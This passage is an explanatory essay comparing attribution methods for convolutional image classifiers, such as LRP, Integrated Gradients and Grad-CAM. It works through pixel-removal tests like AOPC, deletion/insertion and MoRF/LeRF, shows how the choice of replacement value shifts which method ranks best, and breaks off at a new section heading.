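# Comparing attribution methods on convolutional networks: perturbation tests and Relative Attributing Propagation

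## Attribution maps and what it means to compare them

An attribution method takes a trained neural network, one input and one of the network's outputs, and gives every part of the input a score for how much it mattered to that output. For an image, the scores form a grid with one score per pixel or region. Researchers call this grid an attribution map, a heatmap or a saliency map, and often colour it red where a pixel raised the output and blue where a pixel lowered it. Someone who wants to know whether a classifier recognises ships by their hulls or by the water around them can check which of the two is red.

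Different attribution methods give different maps for the same decision. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey, cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Anyone who relies on these maps therefore needs a way to tell which ones to trust. Most often, researchers test a map by removing pixels in the order it ranks them and recording how the network's output changes. *Relative Attributing Propagation* (Nam, Gur and colleagues, 2019) uses such a test, among others, to argue for RAP, its proposed method, which scores units by their influence relative to one another. How much such a test can establish depends on what the network computes and what each method uses from that computation.

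### From pixels to logits

A colour image enters a convolutional network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. The first layer has a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights, often three pixels wide and three high. Training sets the weights. The layer slides each filter across the image and, at each position, multiplies every weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. A filter with negative weights on its left side and positive weights on its right gives a large number where a dark area meets a brighter one to its right, and roughly zero on a plain wall. Each filter's results form a new grid called a feature map, and the next layer's filters run over all of these feature maps.

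Each number in a feature map then passes through a nonlinear function, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result is an activation, and each position in each feature map counts as one unit. Pooling layers shrink the grids. Max-pooling, for example, keeps only the largest value in each two-by-two block. After several rounds of filtering and pooling, a single unit depends on a large part of the image.

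The last layer combines the activations into one raw score per class, called the logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Attribution methods usually start from the logit. A class's probability can fall just because another class's logit has risen, so a map of the probability would mix the input's effects on that class's logit with its effects on the others.

The experiments often use two networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. VGG-16, which researchers at Oxford published in 2014, has thirteen convolutional layers in sequence, followed by three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit of the previous layer. ResNet-50, which Microsoft researchers published in 2015, has fifty layers and adds shortcuts that carry activations past a few layers at a time. Both networks usually come already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of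 labelled photographs. Its standard portion, from the 2012 recognition challenge, has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. For experiments that need less computation, researchers use MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a set of very small colour photographs in ten classes.

All the methods draw on the same arithmetic inside a layer. In the notation of Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, with ReLU as the nonlinear function, a unit $j$ has the activation

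$$a_j=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_i z_{ij}+b_j\Big),\qquad z_{ij}=a_i\,w_{ij}.$$

The contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$, written $z_{ij}$, is the activation of $i$ times the weight on the connection. A unit with activation 2 and a weight of −3 contributes −6. The same unit may contribute positively to one unit above it and negatively to another, and those units also have mixed effects on the logit. Methods differ mainly in how they add up these effects on the way back to the pixels.

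### The methods and their formulas

Here $f(x)$ is the logit of the class in question, $x_i$ is the value of one pixel in one colour channel, and $R_i$ is its score.

The simplest method takes the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied it to image classifiers in 2013:

$$R_i=\left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

A large score means that a tiny change in the pixel would change the logit a lot. Dropping the sign loses the direction of that change, though some versions keep the sign. As Samek and colleagues point out, a gradient map of a car shows what would make the image more or less car-like, rather than which parts of it are evidence for a car.

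Input times gradient multiplies the signed gradient by the pixel's own value:

$$R_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use two investments to explain the difference between the gradient and input times gradient. Suppose capital after ten years is $1.05\,x_1+10\,x_2$, and someone has put \$100,000 into the first investment and \$1,000 into the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment ranks higher and should get the next dollar. Of the final \$115,000, the first investment accounts for \$105,000 and the second for \$10,000, so input times gradient ranks the first higher. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures the return on an extra dollar and input times gradient measures how much each investment contributed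 to the total.

A gradient at a single point can also miss an effect altogether. Sarpong and Commey give the function $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$ at $x=1$. Moving the input from 0 to 1 raises the output by about 0.993, yet the curve has flattened by then and its slope is only about 0.034. Input times gradient gives 0.034 as well. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a reference image $x'$, often a black one, to the actual image:

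$$R_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

In the example, Integrated Gradients recovers the full 0.993. Its scores always add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, the method approximates the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 steps, so it needs that many passes through the network.

Guided Backprop changes how the gradient travels backwards through each ReLU. An ordinary gradient stops at a ReLU whose input was negative in the forward pass. Guided Backprop also stops it wherever the backward signal itself is negative, a rule that Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, set out in words. If $G_j$ is the signal that arrives at a ReLU from above and $s_j$ was that ReLU's input, the signal that continues downwards is

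$$G'_j=\begin{cases}G_j & \text{if } s_j>0 \text{ and } G_j>0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The maps look cleaner as a result, but they are no longer gradients of the network's function, and their scores do not add up to the logit.

Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, usually the last. It gives feature map $A^k$ a weight $\omega_k$, the average gradient of the logit over that map's $Z$ positions, then adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part:

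$$L_{uv}=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \omega_k A^k_{uv}\Big),\qquad \omega_k=\frac1Z\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{uv}}.$$

The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 14 by 14 positions for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, so a Grad-CAM map from that layer is coarse and has to be enlarged to the size of the image.

Occlusion needs no gradients. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey patch over the image and recorded the change in output at each position. With $x_{p\to v}$ for the image whose patch $p$ holds the value $v$ instead of its own content, the score is

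$$R_p=f(x)-f(x_{p\to v}).$$

This measurement is direct but slow, because covering the pixels of a 224 by 224 image one at a time takes more than 50,000 forward passes. The result also depends on the patch. When Ancona and colleagues tried grey squares of several sizes on one picture, the map concentrated on the main subject only with the larger squares.

### Layer-wise Relevance Propagation

Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, or LRP, starts at the top with a quantity called relevance, equal to the logit, and shares it out backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, defined it by a constraint. Total relevance must stay the same from one layer to the next:

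$$\sum_i R_i^{(l)}=\sum_j R_j^{(l+1)}=f(x).$$

This is conservation. Many ways of sharing satisfy it, and two became standard. The epsilon rule gives each lower unit a share in proportion to its contribution:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}\big)}\,R_j.$$

The small number $\epsilon$ keeps the fraction from exploding when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The alpha-beta rule avoids that cancellation by treating positive contributions $z^+$ and negative contributions $z^-$ separately:

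$$R_i=\sum_j\left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}^+}+\beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}^-}\right)R_j,\qquad \alpha+\beta=1.$$

Samek and colleagues set $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=-1$. Nam and colleagues put a minus sign in front of $\beta$ and require $\alpha-\beta=1$, so they write the same setting as $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$. The names LRP-α2β1 and LRP-α1β0 follow this second convention. LRP-α1β0 ignores negative contributions.

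One step with made-up numbers shows how the rules behave. Three lower units have activations 2, 1 and 1. Their weights to upper unit A are 2, 1 and −1, so they contribute 4, 1 and −1, totaling 4. Their weights to upper unit B are 2, −3 and 1, so they contribute 4, −3 and 1, totaling 2. There are no biases. Suppose A has received a relevance of 8 and B a relevance of 2.

Under the epsilon rule with $\epsilon=0$, unit A passes down 8 × 4/4 = 8, 8 × 1/4 = 2 and 8 × (−1/4) = −2. Unit B passes down 2 × 4/2 = 4, 2 × (−3/2) = −3 and 2 × 1/2 = 1. The first lower unit receives 8 + 4 = 12, the second receives 2 − 3 = −1 and the third receives −2 + 1 = −1. The total is still 10. The table adds the other rules, with $\beta$ defined as in the formula above.

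| Rule | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon rule, ε = 0 | 12 | −1 | −1 | 10 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 10 |
| α = 2, β = −1 | 16 | 1.2 | −7.2 | 10 |

All three rules conserve relevance, but they disagree about whether units 2 and 3 count as evidence for or against the class. So a map can conserve relevance and still be wrong. Bach and colleagues made the same point with a more extreme example. They divided a linear classifier's prediction among its inputs in proportion to the absolute value of each input's contribution. The shares add up to the prediction, but they all have the same sign as the prediction, even for inputs that counted against it.

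Conservation also holds less strictly in practice than the equation implies. With $\epsilon=1$ in the example, unit A passes down only 8 × 4/5 = 6.4 of its 8, and the other 1.6 is lost. Some versions of the rule include the bias in the denominator, in which case a bias of 1 would cause the same loss. The alpha-beta rule needs an exception for units whose contributions all have the same sign, because one of its two fractions then has no contributions over which to distribute relevance.

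The treatment of biases decides whether the epsilon rule is a separate method at all. In a ReLU network, suppose the relevance of each upper unit equals its activation times the gradient at that unit, $R_j=a_j g_j$. For an active unit, the contributions plus the bias add up to exactly $a_j$. If that sum is the denominator and $\epsilon$ is zero, then

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{a_j}\,a_j g_j=a_i\sum_j w_{ij}g_j=a_i g_i,$$

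which has the same form one layer down. Inactive units drop out on both sides. At the pixels the result is input times gradient. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, showed this for networks with piecewise linear activations, provided the calculation includes the bias terms. Leave the biases out of the denominator, as in the formula above, and the match holds only for a network that has none. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, a 2025 paper that repeats the derivation for a linear layer, adds a practical point: the gradient route contains no fraction, so it needs no stabiliser and escapes the distortion that one brings.

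Nam and colleagues report a single set of results for input times gradient and use it to represent both epsilon-LRP and DeepLIFT, a related method that compares each activation with the one a reference image produces. They rely on a proof by Ancona and colleagues. The proof equates epsilon-LRP with input times gradient in any ReLU network when the biases are in the denominator, but it equates DeepLIFT with them only when the network has no additive biases and the reference is zero. VGG-16 has biases, so the proof does not cover the substitution for DeepLIFT.

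### Why looking at the maps is not enough

For years the usual way to judge an attribution method was to look at a few maps side by side. Ancona and colleagues object that people prefer maps that match their own expectations, and so may underrate a method that reflects the network's behaviour more closely. In their example, a handwritten zero from MNIST, Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle of the digit, which seems sensible because a hole is good evidence for a zero. The occlusion map was more scattered and looked worse, but when they blanked out pixels in the order each map ranked them, the occlusion map's top pixels at first changed the output faster. Integrated Gradients pulled ahead only after about 20 pixels.

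Attribution maps for an ordinary trained network can't be checked against a correct answer, because nobody has labeled the pixels that the network used. Labeling them would require knowing how the network reached its decision, which, as Nielsen and colleagues observe, is the problem attribution methods exist to solve. If a map of a correctly classified dog highlights the carpet, the method may have failed, or the network may have learned to associate carpets with dogs, and researchers can't tell which from the map alone. They can get around this by building a task with a known shortcut and checking that a network uses it, but that gives them a correct answer only for that network, not for the one they set out to explain.

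Even when the function is fully known, an attribution can depend on the choice of reference input. Sarpong and Commey take $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. Integrated Gradients gives each input one half with the reference (0, 0), but gives the first input 0 and the second 1 with the reference (1, 0). Both results are correct because they explain different changes, the first from both inputs being absent and the second from only the first being present. When a function is linear and the reference is zero, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, epsilon-LRP and one-at-a-time occlusion all agree. Image classifiers are far from linear, so part of the disagreement between maps arises because the methods measure different things.

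The maps don't share a scale either. A gradient is a rate of change, an LRP score is a portion of a logit, and Grad-CAM produces only positive values on a coarse grid, so a 0.3 in one map can't be compared with a 0.3 in another. Removal tests mostly avoid this problem by using only each map's ranking of the pixels.

### Faithfulness and localisation

Many ImageNet photographs have a bounding box around the object, and some have a segmentation mask that marks its exact outline. A localisation score uses these labels as a reference to measure how much of an attribution map falls on the object. It is easy to compute, but it does not measure faithfulness, which is how well the map reflects what the network uses.

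Samek and colleagues write that "a heatmap is not a segmentation mask", and illustrate this with an image of the digit 3. A map that colours in the whole digit would get a perfect localisation score, but it would not explain the decision, since most of those strokes also occur in an 8 or a 9. The digit is recognisable as a 3 partly because strokes are missing on its left side, where the image shows only blank background. Context outside the labelled object can also matter. If something hides the wheels of a bicycle, a network may still classify the picture correctly because of the cyclist, and a faithful map would then have to highlight the cyclist.

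A map can also get a high localisation score without showing what the network relies on. A program trained on human-drawn outlines could produce high-scoring maps for any classifier without using the classifier at all. Sarpong and Commey warn of a milder case, in which a method scores perfectly against the annotations while the network relies on features outside them.

Localisation still has some merit as a test. When a photograph shows one object against a plain wall and the network names it correctly, the evidence probably does lie on the object, so a map that scatters its scores over the wall is suspect. In the experience of Samek and colleagues, maps become more intuitive as classifiers become more accurate, though they add that nothing guarantees a match between human and classifier explanations. But this argument assumes that the network probably relies on the object, when the network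 is what we are examining. This matters particularly for RAP, because Nam and colleagues rest much of their case on boxes and masks.

Testing faithfulness means changing the network's input, which is difficult with convolutional networks because they cannot represent a missing pixel. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 run their filters over a complete rectangle of numbers, so an experimenter has to replace each removed pixel with another, such as a black, average or random one. The network responds to the replacement as it would to any other pixel. A vision transformer avoids this problem because it processes the image as a sequence of patches, and the experimenter can leave some out.

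## Removing pixels in order and measuring the output

To run a removal test on a convolutional network, the experimenter divides the image into regions, which can be single pixels or small squares, and ranks them by their attribution scores. They overwrite the top region, run the network on the altered image and record its output for the class. They repeat this down the ranking, leaving the earlier regions overwritten, and plot the output against the number of regions removed. Averaging these curves over many images gives one curve for each attribution method. If a method ranks regions well, its curve should fall quickly.

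To compare methods, researchers usually reduce each curve to a single number. Samek and colleagues introduced the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. With $x^{(0)}$ for the original image and $x^{(k)}$ for the image after $k$ of $L$ steps,

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L}\Big(f\big(x^{(0)}\big)-f\big(x^{(k)}\big)\Big)\right\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. AOPC is the average drop in output over the steps, with the unaltered image counted as step zero.

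Suppose four regions contribute 4, 3, 1 and −2 to a linear score of 6, and removing a region sets its contribution to zero. One map ranks the regions in that order, and another ranks them in the order 3, 1, 4, −2.

| Regions removed | Score, order 4, 3, 1, −2 | Score, order 3, 1, 4, −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| AOPC | 5.0 | 4.2 |

With the correct order, the drops from 6 are 0, 4, 7, 8 and 6, which average 5.0. With the other order, they are 0, 3, 4, 8 and 6, which average 4.2. In both cases the output rises at the last step because the last region counted against the class. The average AOPC over all possible orders is 3.0, so a map with no information would score about 3 here, not 0. Experimenters usually include a random order for comparison for this reason.

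For a linear score, the AOPC of one image is also a weighted sum of the contributions. If $c_i$ is the contribution of the region removed at step $i$, then

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{L+1-i}{L+1}\,c_i.$$

In the example the weights are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. A region removed early stays removed, so its contribution is part of every later drop. The same happens in real networks, and *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) notes that the first few steps there largely determine the result.

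### From flipped digits to photographs

Bach and colleagues ran an early version of this test, called pixel flipping, in the paper that introduced LRP. Their network was fully connected, not convolutional, and classified MNIST digits with 99.2% accuracy. White pixels had the value −1 and black pixels the value 1, so multiplying a pixel by −1 flipped its color. They flipped the pixels with the highest LRP scores first, and compared the result with flipping pixels whose scores were closest to zero and flipping random pixels. Averaged over all ten digits, flipping the highest-scoring pixels made the prediction for the true class fall fast until another class overtook it. Flipping the near-zero pixels lowered the true class's prediction much more slowly.

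They also flipped only the blank pixels with high scores. This turned threes into eights, so the blank space was part of the evidence for a three. In another experiment, they computed the map for a wrong class and flipped its most negative pixels, which removes the evidence against that class. At some point during the flipping, the network classified the threes as eights, but the same procedure only moderately raised the score for a nine on images of fours.

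Bach and colleagues called this analysis semi-quantitative and admitted that digits slightly favour their method. They tested only LRP's maps, so the experiment showed that LRP's scores carry information about the network, but not whether they carry more than another method's scores. Flipping pixels also suits MNIST in particular, because nearly every pixel is close to black or white.

Samek and colleagues extended the test to colour photographs in 2015 and called it region perturbation. They compared LRP with gradient sensitivity, deconvolution and a random order. Deconvolution, an older method by Zeiler and Fergus, sends a signal back through the filters and drops its negative values at every ReLU. They used 5,040 images each from SUN397 and MIT Places, which contain photographs of scenes, and from ILSVRC2012, the standard portion of ImageNet. A network trained on MIT Places classified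 both sets of scenes, and another classified the ImageNet photographs.

Each step replaced a square of 9 by 9 pixels with random values from a uniform distribution. One square covers 0.157% of the image, so the 100 steps covered 15.7%. The test was repeated 10 times to reduce the effect of chance. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, with the epsilon rule slightly ahead of the alpha-beta rule. Deconvolution came next, and gradient sensitivity came last, scoring below the random order on SUN397.

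With the same network, gradient sensitivity at first did clearly better than random on MIT Places. Samek and colleagues attribute the difference from SUN397 to the training data. The network had learned from MIT Places, so its gradients around SUN397 images describe a region of the input space where it was not properly trained. The test also replaces whole squares, so a poor result does not mean the gradient is wrong about tiny changes.

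All five evaluators were also among the LRP paper's six authors. They argue that the test does not favour LRP, because it uses only the ranking of regions and does not depend on conservation. They also took the sensible precautions of using networks that other researchers had trained and not tuning LRP's parameters for the test. However, the comparison left out input times gradient, which is closely related to the epsilon rule in a ReLU network. So we can't tell from the experiment how much of LRP's lead over the gradient came from propagating relevance and how much from taking the input's value into account.

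AOPC also depends on the images and on the network. The methods beat the random order by a wider margin on ILSVRC2012 than on the scene datasets. Samek and colleagues attribute this to the clutter in scenes, which have evidence almost everywhere. When they tracked a CIFAR-10 network through training, its AOPC rose along with its performance. AOPCs from different networks therefore can't be compared directly.

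### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed a pair of scores that Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, still describe as common and widely used. For the deletion score, the experimenter sets the top-ranked pixels to a constant value, a fixed number at a time, until the whole image is blank. For the insertion score, they start from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restore its pixels, again from the top of the ranking. In both cases they record the probability of the class, $p$, and take the area under the curve. With $N$ steps,

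$$\mathrm{Del}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}p\big(x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{del}}\big),\qquad \mathrm{Ins}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}p\big(x^{(k)}_{\mathrm{ins}}\big).$$

A good map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

Deletion is almost the same measurement as AOPC. AOPC equals the original output minus the average height of the curve. In the four-region example, the average height for the correct order is 1.0, so AOPC is 6 − 1.0 = 5.0. Two experimenters who use the same output, steps and replacement will rank methods identically whether they report AOPC or the area under the curve. Insertion does add information, because it tests the network on different images.

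Petsiuk and colleagues used both scores to test their own method, RISE. It covers the image with thousands of random masks and scores each pixel by the average class probability when that pixel is visible. They compared it with Grad-CAM, with occlusion by a sliding window and with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image. These are their results on ImageNet:

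| Method | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Insertion, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 | 0.109 | 0.615 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 | 0.116 | 0.592 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 | 0.101 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 | 0.098 | 0.666 |

RISE did best in every column. As with LRP, the same people designed the method and the test, but RISE also works almost the same way as the deletion test. It darkens pixels and records the class probability, so we would expect it to do well.

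Insertion scores are better on ResNet-50, but all four methods have better deletion scores on VGG-16. Petsiuk and colleagues write that the values are better for ResNet-50 in general, and they find this intuitive because it is the better classifier. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, give a general reason not to read much into such differences. The score depends directly on the network's output, so a change in the network's usual confidence can alter the score even if the maps are no better or worse.

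Deletion and insertion can also favour different methods. Sharply concentrated maps tend to do well on deletion, and spread-out maps on insertion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues for deletion because the aim is to learn how the network behaves near the original image. Deletion starts from that image and stays near it during the early steps, while insertion starts from an arbitrary image far away. The argument is fair, but it also favours the paper's own method, which did best on deletion, while RISE did best on insertion.

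*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) shows that insertion and deletion scores can rank the same two methods in opposite orders. On ImageNet, RISE had the better insertion score, 0.50 against 0.28 for epsilon-LRP, but epsilon-LRP had the better deletion score, 0.014 against 0.044.

Schinagl and colleagues trained a network to produce maps with low deletion and high insertion scores. Both scores depend only on the order of the pixels, so they replaced the sorting step with a smooth approximation. During training they ranked the squares of a grid instead of single pixels, warning that with single pixels the map-making network could learn to exploit fine-grained artefacts that target weaknesses of the classifier. Their classifiers were vision transformers, but the warning applies to convolutional networks too. A map can get a low deletion score by highlighting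 the pixels whose removal most disrupts the classifier, whether or not those pixels were evidence for the class.

### Which end of the ranking to remove first

Samek and colleagues called their order "most relevant first", or MoRF. The reverse is "least relevant first", or LeRF. With LeRF, a good map should keep the output high for as long as possible. In the four-region example, the LeRF scores are 6, 8, 7, 4 and 0, which give an AOPC of 1.0.

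For a linear score, LeRF adds no information beyond MoRF. The drop from removing the top $k$ regions and the drop from removing all the others add up to the whole score, so the two AOPCs sum to 6 in the example, whatever the ranking. The two orders can differ on which ranking is better only when regions interact.

Suppose an image has three regions, two showing a dog's ears and one showing grass, and the network's logit for "dog" is 6 if at least one ear is visible and 0 otherwise. A good map ranks both ears above the grass, and a worse map ranks the grass between them. Under MoRF, the logit before and after each removal is 6, 6, 0, 0 for the good map and 6, 6, 6, 0 for the worse one. Under LeRF, it is 6, 6, 6, 0 for both. Now suppose the logit is 6 only if both ears are visible. MoRF then gives 6, 0, 0, 0 for both maps, while LeRF gives 6, 6, 0, 0 for the good map and 6, 0, 0, 0 for the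 worse one. So MoRF is sensitive to whether a map ranks highly all the evidence that could sustain the output on its own, and LeRF to whether it gives a low rank to evidence the output depends on.

The usual argument for LeRF is about artefacts, though. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, first removed the top-ranked pixels from ImageNet photographs by turning them black. On VGG-16, several attribution methods changed the output about as much as a random order did. They argue that this happens because randomly scattered black pixels create sharp edges all over the image, which easily confuse the network. A large change in output could then mean that a map's top-ranked pixels were evidence for the network's output, or only that they were scattered. They see the same effect in the experiments of Samek and colleagues and of Ancona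 and colleagues, so gradient sensitivity's poor result on SUN397 may come partly from comparison with a random order that changed the output unusually strongly.

Srinivas and Fleuret removed the lowest-ranked pixels first and measured how much the output for the most confident class changed. Their own method, FullGrad, did better than Grad-CAM, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, because removing the pixels it ranked lowest changed the output least. FullGrad combines input times gradient with the contributions of the biases in every layer, while SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

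Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, cite this argument and use the same order. Their method, PruneGrad, removes the units that contribute least to the prediction for one image, then takes the gradient of the remaining network. It did best on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Birdsnap, a dataset of bird species. They say the test measures specificity, meaning whether the pixels with low scores really are unimportant. Nam and colleagues also used LeRF when they tested RAP.

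Reversing the order leaves the artefacts in place but changes their effect on the score. An artefact that lowers the output improves a method's score under MoRF but worsens it under LeRF, so a random order no longer looks good. However, this also puts grainy maps at a disadvantage. In a smooth map such as Grad-CAM's, the low-ranked pixels form large blocks of background, and blacking them out creates few edges. A gradient map also has low-ranked pixels scattered across the object, so removing them creates many edges, which can lower the output even if the network did not use those pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret claim only that their version "partially decouples" artefacts from the removal of evidence.

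LeRF also reveals little about the top of the ranking. When the evidence lies on the object, any map that ranks the whole object above the background will keep the output high for most of the test, whichever part of the object it ranks highest. Researchers can report both orders rather than relying on one. Schinagl and colleagues, for example, track how many images the network still classifies correctly as they remove regions from the top of the ranking and, separately, from the bottom.

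### Step size, output and sign

If the experimenter removes two regions at a time in the four-region example, the orders 4, 3, 1, −2 and 3, 4, 1, −2 give the same curve. Removing one at a time separates them, with AOPCs of 5.0 and 4.8. Smaller steps show more of the ranking but require more forward passes. Larger regions need fewer, but the result then doesn't depend on how a map ranks the pixels inside each region, and that ranking is the main advantage of a detailed map over a coarse one.

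Experimenters also have to decide when to stop altering pixels. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) reports that most studies alter every pixel but that some stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50%. Samek and colleagues stopped at 15.7% because they were interested only in the most relevant regions. Altering every pixel also tests the lower part of the ranking, but many of the measurements then come from images with hardly any of the original left.

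The choice between logits and probabilities changes how much each removal seems to matter. Suppose the class in the four-region example competes with one other class, whose logit stays at 0. The original score of 6 then gives a probability of 0.998. Removing the region that contributes 4 lowers the probability to 0.881, a drop of 0.117. Removing the region that contributes 3 then lowers it to 0.269, a drop of 0.612. The second removal seems to matter about five times as much as the first, although it lowers the logit by less. The probability changes little when it is close to 1, so a deletion curve can stay flat at first even when the map is right. Bach and colleagues showed both quantities beside their examples of flipped digits, which makes this effect easy to spot.

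An experimenter can rank regions by their signed scores or by their absolute values, and can measure either the drop in the output or the size of its change in either direction. With signed scores, LeRF first removes the region with the strongest evidence against the class. With absolute values, it first removes the region whose score is closest to zero, as in the near-zero version of pixel flipping.

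In the four-region example, which ranking scores better depends on these choices. Ranking by absolute value puts the −2 region third and lowers the MoRF AOPC from 5.0 to 4.4, so the signed ranking scores better. Srinivas and Fleuret used LeRF and measured the absolute change as a fraction of the original output. By that measure, the average change over the same five points is 0.37 for the signed ranking and 0.33 for the absolute one. Lower is better here, so the absolute ranking scores better, even though the contributions are the same and both rankings use the correct values.

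Srinivas and Fleuret found a similar dependence in practice. Taking absolute values, as FullGrad does, worked well in their removal tests on photographs but poorly when the task was to turn an MNIST eight into a three by removing pixels. That task requires identifying the pixels that count for the eight and against the three. A version that kept the signs did much better on the digit task but worse on the removal tests. Hesse and colleagues compared 23 attribution methods and found that signed scores often did better than absolute ones, contrary to earlier work. They first fine-tuned the network on images with missing patches, then removed one patch at a time and measured the drop in the logit.

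## What replaces the removed pixels

The simplest replacement for a removed pixel is a constant colour, usually black or the mean colour of the training images. Blurring replaces the pixel with an average of its surroundings, and noise replaces it with a random value. Shuffling swaps the removed pixels with others from the same image, while inpainting fills the gap with a plausible patch based on the remaining pixels. Setting a pixel to zero makes it black if the image has its original values, but gives it the mean colour if the mean has already been subtracted, as it has in the input to most networks.

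*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) uses a medical model with blood sugar as an input to show why no value simply means "missing". A blood sugar of zero would kill the patient, so zero is a poor substitute for a missing measurement. The article is about the reference image in Integrated Gradients, but removal tests have the same problem. If an experimenter replaces the black parts of a killer whale with black, nothing changes and the output can't fall, however much the network relied on those parts. Blur does little to a patch of clear sky but destroys the texture of fur. Noise doesn't always leave the same pixel values unchanged, but a random value can land close to the original, so the article suggests averaging over several draws.

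### One score, two rankings

The replacement can decide which pixel matters most, even when the model is as simple as possible. Take the score $f(x)=x_1+3x_2$ with inputs 5 and 2, which gives an output of 11. Replacing pixel $i$ with the value $v$ lowers the output by

$$w_i\,(x_i-v),$$

where $w_i$ is the pixel's weight.

| Replacement | Drop from pixel 1 | Drop from pixel 2 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
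| 0 | 5 | 6 | Pixel 2 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | Tie |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | Pixel 1 |
| 3 | 2 | −3 | Pixel 1 |

With a replacement value of 3, "removing" pixel 2 even raises the output. Each ranking is correct for the replacement value it uses, as with the choice of reference in Integrated Gradients. For a linear score, Integrated Gradients with the reference value $v$ assigns each pixel exactly the drop caused by replacing it with $v$, so an experimenter can guarantee the method a perfect result by using the same value as the reference and the replacement.

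*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for a linear model with any number of pixels, any map that ranks pixels by $w_ix_i$ gets the lowest deletion score when removed pixels are replaced with zero. Input times gradient, Integrated Gradients with a zero reference, occlusion and RISE all rank pixels this way on a linear model. The printed proof is missing a minus sign, but the conclusion is right.

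They also claim that with uniform noise the best maps are the gradient and SmoothGrad, which both rank pixels by $w_i$. This does not follow from their own definitions. Their appendix defines the deletion score as the area under the logit curve, where lower is better, and adds to each removed pixel a random number between 0 and 1, which averages ½. If $w_{(i)}$ is the weight of the pixel altered at step $i$, the expected output after $k$ steps is

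$$f(x)+\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_{(i)}.$$

Adding a positive amount to a positively weighted pixel raises the output. Altering the pixels with the smallest weights first therefore gives the lowest score, and following the gradient's order gives the highest. In the two-pixel example, the expected output rises from 11 to 13 in either order, but after the first pixel it is 12.5 in the gradient's order and 11.5 in the opposite order. The matching claim about insertion has the same problem.

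Ranking pixels by gradient would be best if the noise had a negative mean. If all the weights are positive, it would also be best in a test that scored the size of the change in either direction. If the noise averages zero, the expected output of a linear model doesn't change, so all rankings tie.

The proposition also differs from the same paper's experiments, which replace pixels with noise instead of adding noise to them. Replacing a pixel with noise that averages ½ gives an expected drop of $w_i(x_i-\tfrac12)$, which matches neither the gradient nor input times gradient. Picard and colleagues' broader conclusion still holds, because the two-pixel example is enough to show that the best ranking for a linear model depends on the replacement.

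### Lost evidence or a strange image

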